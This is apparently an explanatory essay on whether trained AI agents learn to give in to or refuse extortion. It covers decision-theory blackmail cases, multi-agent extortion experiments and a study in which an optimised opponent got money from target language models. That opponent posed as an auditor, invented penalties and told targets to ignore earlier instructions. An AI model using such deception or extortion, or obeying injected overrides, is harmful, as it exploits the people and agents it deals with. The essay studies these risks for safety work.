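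All three training runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced this deterrence, but a 1.7-billion-parameter version didn't learn it and kept undercutting the rival's last price by a few cents. The models that did learn it earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so complying benefited them. The experiment is evidence that a language model can learn to obey a punisher that announces nothing, but not that it would keep obeying one that left it worse off overall.

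By the end of training, these models had stopped exploring. Every price in a batch was the same, so the training method, which compares the samples in a batch, provided no further learning signal. In Christiano's formula, ε had fallen to roughly zero, where the manipulator loses nothing by punishing. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both copies kept the price high although neither would have responded to a cut, and in the first run a 10% cut would have gained 39% of a period's competitive profit. An agent that has stopped exploring in this way might keep paying long after the extortionist had gone, whereas the learners in the prisoner's dilemma went back to defecting because they were still learning.

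### Who would do the extorting?

A commenter on Christiano's post noted that implicit extortion seems to take about as much foresight as avoiding it, so if reinforcement learners lack that foresight, the manipulator has to be someone else. Christiano agreed and suggested that it could be a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained by a method that builds on human judgment, or a reinforcement learner whose reward function encourages extortion. He also thinks hardly anyone extorts evolution, which has no defence against it, because the manipulator would have to plan over many generations of the target. Humans can do that with bacteria, and they make an extra effort to wipe out strains that develop resistance to an antibiotic, which would be impractical if resistance were common.

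Newer experiments have produced mixed results on whether learners can themselves learn to punish. Tran and Yu trained models against a second rival, which kept undercutting them unless they answered with a costly price war. Fighting would have been profitable within a single episode, but none of the models learned to do it. In nine runs, each model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. They did learn to fight when the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained on the result. By contrast, the trading agents in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) sold faster after a partner deviated, which lowered the price the partner got and is consistent with learned punishment.

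A developer can also train a learner to look further ahead. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language-model agent on its total reward over five games, while its opponent updated after each game. That total depended partly on how the first agent's play changed what the opponent learned, so the first agent learned to steer its opponent into exploitable outcomes.

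Christiano didn't consider implicit extortion an existential risk. He argued that every agent can engage in it, so it would waste resources on conflict without shifting the balance of influence between agents, and should "wash out in the long run". The commenter replied that the balance could shift if developers can align only short-sighted reinforcement learners while unaligned AIs plan further ahead. Christiano agreed that implicit extortion could change which kinds of AI are most important economically, but thought this mattered less than the new conflict extortion would create. His best guess was that the change would be for the better, because reinforcement learners seem relatively hard to align. He weakened his claim to say that implicit extortion doesn't seem to have a big effect on the balance.

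Christiano was asked what his argument implied for the view that humans are reinforcement learners. He said the view is plausible only with a very carefully constructed reward function, since people do things like die for a cause. A designer could likewise reward an AI for doing whatever a chosen decision theory recommends, or build in vindictiveness, and his argument wouldn't apply to the resulting agent. In the $100 example, a bonus worth $60 for refusing would raise the value of refusal from −$150 to −$90, and the agent would stop paying. A manipulator able to do more damage might respond by raising it to $170, which would make paying the better option again. The developer would also need a way to tell extortion from a legitimate bill, so that the agent gets the bonus only for refusing extortion.

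## Does training with predictors and copies teach refusal or concession?

A developer who wants to reward refusal has to design the bonus and decide when the agent gets it. Ordinary rewards might also teach the agent to refuse, if it trains among parties that can predict its behaviour and don't threaten agents that won't give in. But such training could equally teach it to give in. The result depends largely on whether the agent learns to judge each act after seeing the facts or to judge its policy as a whole.

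### A threat from an accurate predictor

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential agents take both boxes, and only an updateless agent leaves the $1,000. Similarly, when an accurate predictor makes a threat, causal and evidential agents give in, and only an updateless agent refuses.

*Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who holds a secret that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the agent pays $1,000, and she can't stop it once it is running. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then learns by letter that the program is running.

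A causal agent pays, because paying costs it $1,000 and refusing costs it $1,000,000. An evidential agent also pays, because it already knows that the program is running, so refusing would be evidence that it will lose the $1,000,000. Before the letter came, both would gladly have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An updateless agent refuses without being bound, even after the letter has arrived, because it compares policies. A policy of paying loses $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing gives a perfect predictor no reason to start the program.

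This verdict depends on how often the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, which still beats paying $1,000. Above 0.1%, paying is better. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which its agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this is probably a misprint for 0.11%.) More generally, if an extortionist demands *P* and threatens damage *D*, refusing is the better policy when

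threat rate against refusers ÷ threat rate against payers < *P* ÷ *D*

If an extortionist threatens everyone alike, the left-hand side is 1, and an updateless agent pays whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. It is harder to say whether refusing works against an opponent who committed to its threats first, regardless of what it predicted.

Evidential agents have a different weakness, which is that they can be induced to pay without being threatened. In another of the paper's cases, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. Once the letter has come, paying would prove that the house is sound, so the evidential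 agent pays. Causal and updateless agents refuse because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. The evidential agent therefore pays $1,000 whenever its house is sound, and has termites just as often as the other agents.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the advice to refuse blackmail insane. Suppose that paying a blackmailer $1 once would save you from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain that you'll never face anything similar again, so refusing sends no signal to anyone. Schwarz argues that you should obviously pay. Someone who would refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but you already are being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

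Schwarz also disputes that refusers do better. Among agents who have already received the demand, he argues, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better only if we also count the demands they never receive. He accepts that counting these makes sense for an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole lifetime, but adds that no rule is safe everywhere, because somebody might punish agents for using it.

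A developer training an agent, like the engineer, would want to count how the agent's tendency to pay or refuse affects whether it is threatened at all. The standard updates described earlier leave this out, because they compare paying with refusing after the threat has arrived. Schwarz would instead get the agent to refuse by changing what it wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be exposed than pay, much like the vindictive agents in Christiano's discussion.

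### How good does the predictor have to be?

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, includes a working agent that compares whole policies. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't always settle on one probability for each way the world might be. It can keep a set of possible environments and score a policy by its expected reward in the worst of them. The researchers gave their agent a small version of Newcomb's problem:

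| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's probability *p* of taking one box. If its accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor (α = 1) therefore forecasts one-boxing at exactly the agent's own rate, and a useless one (α = 0.5) tosses a coin. The average reward is

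10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*)

Moving *p* from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) and subtracts 1, so one-boxing is better when the accuracy α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. The researchers didn't simulate the rival agents, but they state that a causal agent would take both boxes and an evidential agent would take one, for what they consider the wrong reason.

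The agent's model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent only had to calculate each policy's value and pick the highest, without learning anything from rewards. The experiment shows that comparing policies gives the right answer when the agent knows how the predictor responds to it, but it is no evidence that training would give an agent that knowledge.

By the same calculation, refusing threats is the better policy only if the predictor is much more accurate. The extortionist from earlier demands 10 and threatens damage of 30. If it forecasts payment by the same formula and makes its threat whenever it forecasts payment, always refusing costs 30(1 − α) on average and always paying costs 10α, so refusing is better only when α is above 0.75. With the sums in the blackmail case, α has to be above 99.9%. The transparent Newcomb problem involves the same $1,000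 and $1,000,000, but leaving the $1,000 is the better policy there once accuracy is slightly over 50%.

Good performance on Newcomb's problem is a poor guide to how an agent will respond to extortion. An agent that trains among mediocre predictors and learns the best policy for every situation it meets could learn both to take one box and to pay extortionists.

### Two lessons from the same rewards

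Now suppose that the predictors are excellent, so that refusing really is the better policy. Training could still teach the agent to pay, because several rules may fit the same rewards, as they do when an agent trains only on offers. Here are three rules that an agent might pick up:

| Situation | Follow the policy that does best overall | Do what a powerful party visibly wants | Pick the best act once the facts are in |
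|---|---|---|---|
| An offer of 30 for a job that costs 10 | Does the job | Does the job | Does the job |
| A partner bound to copy the agent's move | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes both boxes |
| A threat from an accurate predictor | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

Training on the first three situations can eliminate the rule of picking the best act once the facts are settled, since an agent that follows it seldom gets the million in the Newcomb problem. But this training doesn't distinguish following the best policy from doing what a powerful party wants, because both earn full reward. The predictor in the Newcomb problem has made clear what it rewards, so an agent that leaves the $1,000 may have worked out that this is a good policy or may simply have learned to go along with whoever fills the boxes.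 The two rules lead to different acts only when someone threatens the agent. Which rule a given agent would learn is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what the agent believed before training.

Adding threats to the training doesn't easily settle whether agents learn to refuse or concede. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent with the good policy repeatedly sees full boxes, leaves the $1,000 and collects $1,000,000, so it often experiences a large reward after the right act. With threats, the good policy is to refuse, but a perfect predictor never threatens an agent that would. That agent therefore never experiences a successful refusal, only rounds in which nothing happens. If the predictor occasionally makes mistakes, the agent does refuse some threats, but each refusal is followed by the threatened damage.

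*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related problem with learning by experiment when others can model the agent. In one example, an agent that sometimes tries random actions applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might pay off, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may not think a one-off worth punishing. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that steals routinely, so the agent's experiments would make stealing look better than it is.

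The error is in the opposite direction for a threatened agent, because refusing once as an experiment brings the full damage, even though refusing consistently would have prevented the threat.

### Predictions that make themselves true

So far, the predictor has not told the agent its forecast. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a predictor can also control an agent by choosing what to tell it. The agent may respond to an announced forecast, so the forecast is accurate only if the agent still does what was predicted after hearing it. Let *f*(*x*) be what the agent does on hearing the prediction *x*. A prediction is self-consistent when *f*(*x*) = *x*. When several predictions are self-consistent, the predictor can choose what the agent does by choosing which of them to announce.

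Suppose an extortionist can do damage of 30 and can announce that the agent will pay 25, 5 or nothing. If it announces a payment, it also commits to doing the damage unless it receives that amount. If it announces that the agent will pay nothing, it makes no threat. An agent that always gives its best response will pay 25 if that is the announcement, because 25 is less than 30. For the same reason it will pay 5 if the announcement is 5, and it will pay nothing if there is no threat. All three predictions would come true, so the extortionist can announce 25, the most profitable one, and still be accurate.

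But the agent's rule determines which predictions can be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent chooses how it responds to predictions, and can do so to its own advantage. If it never pays more than 5, a prediction that it will pay 25 is false. If it never pays at all, the only accurate prediction is that it will pay nothing. An agent could also do the opposite of whatever it hears, which would make any prediction announced to it wrong.

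This makes training on visible, accurate predictions risky. If every forecast an agent sees comes true, and it earns rewards by preparing for what the forecasts describe, it may learn to treat a forecast of its own behaviour as a fact outside its control. It would then act as predicted, so an extortionist who predicted that it would pay could choose the amount. This extends the warning from Demski and Garrabrant, who don't discuss this kind of training.

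An updateless agent would choose its responses in advance, but Demski and Garrabrant see a deep difficulty with this because its earlier self has to foresee every possible situation. An agent smaller than its world can't do that, so it has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes. A trained agent may well have the same trouble with a kind of threat that its developers didn't foresee.

### Training a model against copies of itself

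Copies raise the same issue as predictors, because an agent's decision is strong evidence of what its copy decides. In 2026, researchers trained a language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, against itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. In some versions, the lone defector got 10 instead of 2.

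The 32 prompts presented this game in many forms. Two stallholders at a fair could hold or slash their prices, and two climbing teams could take turns in an icy gully or force their way up. In others, the model just had to name a colour, with warm colours counting as cooperation. Each prompt told the model that the other player was an instance of the same model reading the same text. None used words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but the model reliably recognised the game.

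For each prompt, the researchers sampled a group of 16 answers. An answer's grade was the average number of points it would score against the other 15, and the update made an answer more or less likely according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate:

- A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 24/15 = 1.6.
- A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47.
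- The average over the whole group is 0.75.

The update therefore favours defection. With these payoffs, the gap between the two grades is 17/15, or about 1.13, however many answers cooperate. Yet a model that cooperates with probability *p* earns *p* on average against its copy, so every step towards defection lowers its average payoff. If all 16 answers are the same, their grades are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

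The method makes the same mistake as the learner in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb example. It measures how well one answer would do against the others as they stand, and ignores that an update which changes this answer also changes the others. The researchers graded within groups because doing so was stable and took little compute. They thought scoring each answer against a separate group would have changed only the speed and stability of learning.

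Training converged after 70 steps, and the model's reasoning had changed along with its choices. In a sample answer to the stallholder prompt from the first step, the model noted that slashing its price was better whatever the other stall did, but held its price because an identical model would make the same choice. In a sample from step 70, it again noted that the other stall was run by the same model, but slashed its price because that was better whatever the other stall did.

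The change also appeared in questions that didn't involve a game. When the researchers asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as before. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, the model switched on 24 questions from an answer only an evidential reasoner would give to one only a causal reasoner would give, and it switched the other way on 2. Only 3 of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract.

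It is harder to tell what the model learned about its own choices, because evidential agents can defect as well as causal ones. An evidential agent cooperates with its copy only if its choice is good evidence of what the copy will do. If it already knows that it cooperates exactly 60% of the time, its choice in this round is no further evidence about the copy, so it defects. The researchers calculate that with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, an evidential agent also defects if it starts out thinking that every rate of cooperation is equally likely. A model could therefore learn to defect without changing its decision theory, though this model's answers to the abstract questions suggest that it did more than learn to defect.

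The new attitude also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, the model never agreed that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when they asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, the model answered no in all 20 samples both before and after training.

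The researchers acknowledge that they built a very simple environment and made several design choices to make the effect easy to observe. Developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror the prisoner's dilemma with a copy so directly. More ordinary multi-agent training might also push models towards causal reasoning. That push could be much weaker and noisier, but there could also be far more of this training. Training for the attitudes a developer wants might easily override this push. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

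### From causal reasoning to paying

None of the training prompts involved a threat, and the researchers didn't test whether the model became readier to pay an extortionist. That can only be inferred, and the inference is less direct than it looks because causal and evidential agents both pay the blackmailer with the automatic program. A model that moves from evidential to causal reasoning therefore won't become readier to pay her, and it will stop paying when it gets a letter about termites. So the 24 benchmark answers are weak evidence of whether the training made the model readier to pay.

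The answers to the open question are more worrying. Before training, when the model favoured an alternative to causal decision theory, it mostly named functional, updateless or similar theories, which recommend refusing. If training erodes the model's support for these theories, it removes a reason to refuse that the model already had. But a model's opinion about decision theory may have little to do with what it does when someone threatens its user's files. A causal agent also has an ordinary reason to refuse if it expects future extortionists to look at its record, a possibility that Schwarz's example deliberately rules out.

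In the experiment, rewards pushed a capable language model towards an act that looks better in each comparison but leaves the model worse off overall. The experiment is weaker evidence that training changed the model's views on decision theory. Standard updates work the same way when a threat has already arrived, so a model could learn to give in without forming any view about causal decision theory.

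The researchers also suggest defences. A developer could train or instruct the model to work out which policy it would want all its instances to follow, and then follow it. In the original game, such a model always cooperates, so the update has no defections to reinforce. This fails if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 2, because the best shared policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time, and the update can reinforce the remaining defections. The researchers think teaching a model to randomise internally would be dangerous, and propose giving it an outside source of random numbers. Developers could also tell the model to reason causally during training, in the hope that it attributes the behaviour to the instruction and drops it when the instruction is gone. The researchers note that this could instead produce more defection for the training to reinforce.

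The first of these defences would also work quite well against the extortionist who demands 10 and forecasts accurately. Never paying is the best policy in that case, so the agent doesn't need to randomise, and if it never pays, there are no payments for training to reinforce. But the agent would already have to refuse every time when training begins. If it still paid in one of 16 answers to a threat, that answer would get the highest grade in its group.

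## What happened when learning agents faced extortioners in experiments?

Most experiments on extorting learning agents use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. "Extortion" has a special meaning in this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can choose a strategy that fixes how the two players' scores are related, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to keep its own gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the target's gain:

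*X* − *P* = χ × (*Y* − *P*), with χ greater than 1

Here *X* and *Y* are the extortioner's and the target's average scores per round, *P* is what each gets when both defect, and χ is the multiple.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) gives an example called Extort-2, which has a multiple of 2. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Extort-2 cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round: 8/9 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only Extort-2 cooperated, 1/3 if only the target cooperated, and 0 if both defected.

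If the target always cooperates, play switches between mutual cooperation and rounds in which the extortioner defects alone. The extortioner leaves mutual cooperation one time in nine and returns to it one time in three, so the players spend three quarters of the rounds there. The extortioner then averages 3 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.5, and the target averages 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The same calculation works for other targets:

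| How often the target cooperates | Extortioner's average | Target's average | Gains over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.47 | 1.74 | 1.47 and 0.74 |
| Always | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 and 1.25 |

The target can score at most 2.25 against this opponent and does best by cooperating every time, although it would score 3 if both players always cooperated. Press and Dyson conclude that a player that simply evolves towards higher scores does best by giving in.

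Extortion in this game is quite different from a threat to wreck a database. The extortioner's only punishment is to defect, which a self-interested player would do in a single round anyway. A target that refuses gets 1, the same as if both players had always defected. A target that complies does better than that, whereas someone who pays a ransom ends up worse off than before the attack. Press and Dyson compare their game to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. As with a threat, though, the target gives its best response to a strategy it treats as fixed.

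Refusing Extort-2 costs the extortioner twice as much as it costs the target, which gives the target some bargaining power. But the target can use that power only if the extortioner notices the refusal and changes its strategy. Press and Dyson say that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better than giving in. (*Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies that hold out.)

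People sometimes give in to extortion as well. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

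### Agents that discover extortion

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents can learn to extort without anyone showing them how. The experiments used naive learners and learning-aware agents. A naive learner updates its policy after each batch of games and ignores that its partner may be learning too. A learning-aware agent is rewarded for its total score over the whole period in which its partner learns, so it can gain from moves that change what the partner learns. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner lost 1.

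Meulemans and colleagues began with a simplified version in which each strategy depended only on the previous round and they could calculate the updates exactly. The learning-aware agents came to extort the naive learners, even when they started by always defecting. The researchers then fitted Press and Dyson's formula to the strategies from 64 training runs. The formula fitted these strategies well but 64 random ones poorly. They didn't expect a perfect match, partly because their agents earned reward throughout the partner's learning, whereas Press and Dyson's strategies are designed only for the final outcome.

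In another experiment, neural networks trained over 20 successive games of ten rounds each. The learning-aware agent kept defection low in the early games and exploited its partner's cooperation in the later ones. Its strategy is similar to that of the manipulator in Christiano's account of implicit extortion, who starts by rewarding payment.

In another game, two players collected apples that grew only while a nearby river was clean enough, and each could briefly freeze the other. The learning-aware agent got its naive partner to do more of the cleaning. Although the naive partner was extorted in this sense, it earned more than it did against agents trained by rival methods, because the two players fought less and the river stayed cleaner.

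When Meulemans and colleagues let two learning-aware agents that had learned extortion play each other, the agents gradually became cooperative. An extortion strategy rewards a partner for cooperating more, so each agent taught the other to cooperate. But without naive partners in the training pool, learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

### Extortion between agents that adapt during play

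In that experiment, the researchers decided in advance which agents would be naive and which would be learning-aware. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues let each agent play both roles. Their agents' weights changed slowly over training, and the agents also adapted within each game (in-context learning).

Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues, and agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues tried a standard policy gradient method and a new one, in which the agent learns to predict how the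 game will continue, simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts towards the moves that do better. With either method, agents learned to cooperate with each other, in experiments repeated over ten random seeds.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during the game and settle on the best response.

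They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by drawing it into unfair cooperation. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with the prediction-based method and about 1.25 with the standard method. Both are much better than the 0 from mutual defection, but only 1.25 beats the 1 from mutual cooperation. The target must have done poorly in that case, because with these payoffs a player whose partner averages 1.25 can average at most 0.5.

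Weis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the standard method had produced a better extortioner or an easier target. They suspected from the irregular play that this extortioner had learned a complicated strategy tailored to its target. The extortioner trained by the prediction-based method behaved more like a regular extortioner.

Next, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. Within each game, each agent's extortion attempts made the other cooperate more, and the updates between games reinforced this. Pairs trained by the prediction-based method moved towards cooperation. Pairs trained by the standard method did so at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The researchers attributed this to unstable training.

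Finally, they made two changes to the original training to see what the cooperation depended on. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the game which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In the other, they removed the random fixed strategies, so that agents trained only against another learner. For the prediction-based method, this also meant replacing the games used to pretrain the agent. Both versions ended in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to adapt during the game, and an agent that never meets varied partners has little reason to learn how. Without that adaptation, the agent's partner can't exploit it, but also can't draw it into cooperating.

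### Can an agent be responsive without being extortable?

In these experiments, agents could be extorted because they responded to how their partners played, which also led them to cooperate. Removing this responsiveness protected them from extortion, but each then earned 0 per round instead of 1. A developer who tried to prevent extortion by making an agent ignore what others do might therefore lose the deals the training was meant to enable.

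But responsiveness led to cooperation only when both agents could shape each other. The frozen agent kept adapting its behaviour to a partner that had trained specifically to exploit it, but its weights never changed. A model released with fixed weights is in much the same position. It can adapt within a conversation, but an opponent can practise against it indefinitely. Weis and colleagues suggest that training on diverse partners could be a scalable way to get cooperation from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. Such training could also produce agents that are easy to extort once their weights stop changing.

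Mutual extortion doesn't always end in cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues analysed an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which simulates some of the partner's future updates and learns how to influence them. Agents that looked a few updates ahead cooperated, but those that looked 20 ahead tried to extort each other, and both earned little. One of the 20-update policies successfully extorted a new naive learner.

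The prisoner's dilemma is also unusually favourable to mutual extortion, because each extortioner demands cooperation, which creates value. Suppose two agents instead threatened to damage each other unless they received money. If both paid, they would only be exchanging money, and whenever one refused, the damage would be a pure loss. These experiments provide no evidence that agents would learn to avoid that situation.

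An agent might avoid the trade-off if it could recognise extortioners and respond only to other partners. Knight and colleagues developed a method for detecting extortion from a record of play. It estimates how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, finds the extortion strategy closest to those four numbers, and measures the remaining distance. The player may be an extortioner if the distance is small and the strategy's multiple is above 1.

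The method needs a fairly long record. In a 20-round sample against a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting, Extort-2 cooperated in 2 of 2, 1 of 5, 3 of 8 and 0 of 4 cases after the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These frequencies don't satisfy the exact definition of extortion, even though the strategy does. Knight and colleagues ran each match in their tournament 60 times, for 2,000 rounds each time. With that much data, the median estimate of Extort-2's multiple was 2.005.

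The tournament had 204 strategies, and in it Extort-2 did badly by the measure that matters to a self-interested player:

| Strategy | Share of matches won | Rounds of mutual defection | Average score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved strategy | 23% | 9% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Tit for tat (copies the partner's last move) | 0% | 16% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extort-2 | 85% | 65% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Always defect | 93% | 80% | 1.81 | 203 |

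Extort-2 usually beat its partner but spent most of its time in mutual defection, because many partners did not give in. The top strategies cooperated with each other and extorted weaker ones. This behaviour came from a process that selected for high scores, not from deliberate design, and Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the ability to recognise extortion.

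That result is encouraging for a developer who wants an agent to tell partners apart, though the same selection also led the strategies to extort. The detection method also depends on many rounds of a game with known payoffs. An extortionist who makes a single demand leaves no history of play to analyze, so the agent would have to judge the demand by its content.

### Profit-seeking opponents against language models

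Opponents can also practise against language models. In *Profit is the Red Team* (March 2026), Wang, Politi and colleagues built an opponent that learned to take money from a fixed target model in four economic games. GPT-5.2 played the opponent, and a search program improved its instructions by repeatedly writing variants, trying each in several games and keeping the most profitable. The program's only feedback was the opponent's profit, so nobody had to define what counts as an attack.

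In the bargaining game, two players divide 100. Each has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40 for them to share, and either player can walk away with 0. Wang and colleagues tested the opponent on six target models before and after the search, with 20 games for each condition. They then had each target model summarise the mistakes in its worst games, added the resulting rules to its prompt, and tested it against the same opponent:

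| Target model | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the opponent got roughly half of the surplus. Afterwards, every target lost money on average, although it could have broken even by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B typically accepted 5 of the 100 and then paid its cost of 30.

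GPT-5.2's average makes it look more resistant to extortion than it was. Every deal produces a combined surplus of 40, but GPT-5.2's average and its opponent's add up to only 26. If both averages come from the same 20 games, GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of them and lost about 20 in each deal.

The opponent's profit also rose in the other three games against every target. In a trading game with a surplus of 40, the opponent averaged more than 40 against five of the six models, so those models sold at a loss. In a game about funding a shared project worth 70 to each player, GPT-OSS-120B ended up paying the full 100. (The paper labels its confidence intervals as ranges for the increase in profit, but they actually fit the opponent's average after the search. The increases are mostly so large that this hardly matters.)

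With the added rules, the targets gained in the bargaining game instead of losing, but every model got less than half of the 20 that an equal split would have given it. The rules also had an advantage because they were tested against the same opponent whose tricks they described. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the targets mostly held up when the search started again against them, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of training.

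The opponent posed as a test administrator or auditor, misdescribed how the game calculated scores, and claimed that a deadline or a technical rule left only a few options. It also made misleading commitments. In the auction, it sometimes suggested that both sides keep their bids low and then bid more than it had suggested. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it relied mainly on negotiation-style tactics, although in several of the messages they reproduce, the opponent also told the target to ignore earlier instructions.

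Some of these messages were threats. The opponent warned that a high bid would be invalid, or that a target offering too little could be audited or blacklisted. But the opponent could not impose any of these penalties, and refusing always left the target with at least 0. The models lost money because they believed false claims, whereas the frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' experiment was exploited because it correctly adapted to a real strategy.

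These two weaknesses may need opposite remedies. Training a model to work out its best response more reliably should protect it against invented penalties, since the best response to them is to refuse. That training would not protect it against an extortionist who can carry out the threat, and might make it more willing to pay. A model that acts only on commitments it can verify would ignore a bluff, but it would still act on a credible threat.

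### From toy games to deployed models

Weis and colleagues trained small networks only on the prisoner's dilemma, with two possible moves. They expect the result to extend to foundation models, which also adapt in context, but they didn't test any. The experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues, in which one language-model agent learned to steer another, makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show how a language model would treat a partner it recognised as an extortionist.

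Repetition also matters, because a hundred rounds give the extortioner time to teach its target that complying gives better results than refusing. A deployed agent might get only one demand from a stranger and have to rely on what it had learned before. None of these studies measured how an agent trained in one game responds to a demand in another.

The targets in these games could also always avoid a loss. In the version that Weis and colleagues used, a player who always defects gets at least 0, and in Wang and colleagues' games the target could always refuse without a loss. Someone who faces a real threat doesn't have that option, because refusing brings damage. This difference may matter less than it seems for a plain reinforcement learner, which learns only from the gap between the payoffs for complying and refusing. A language model might well respond differently when complying only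 limits a loss, since people usually do, but these experiments don't test that.

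## How can a threat be told from an offer?

A developer who wants an agent to accept offers and refuse threats has to tell the two apart, and the payoffs for saying yes or no aren't enough to do that. Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

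Compare this with an ordinary sale. Alice has $9,500 and a recipe she can't use herself, and Bob has a kitchen but no money. If Bob used the recipe, he would earn $10,000 and Alice would gain $500 from the publicity. She asks for $1,000 of his earnings.

| | Bob agrees | Bob refuses | Alice never approaches Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Alice 11,000, Bob 9,000 | Alice 9,500, Bob 0 | Alice 10,000, Bob 10,000 |
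| Recipe | Alice 11,000, Bob 9,000 | Alice 9,500, Bob 0 | Alice 9,500, Bob 0 |

Once Alice has made her proposal, Bob faces the same choice whether it is a threat or an offer. Baumann concludes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, the two sides negotiate over what they gain by avoiding the worst outcome.

He finds the differences outside that choice. Giving in to extortion encourages others to extort Bob, while a successful bargain encourages them to trade with him. Bob also has reason to guard against extortion and make trade easier long before anyone approaches him.

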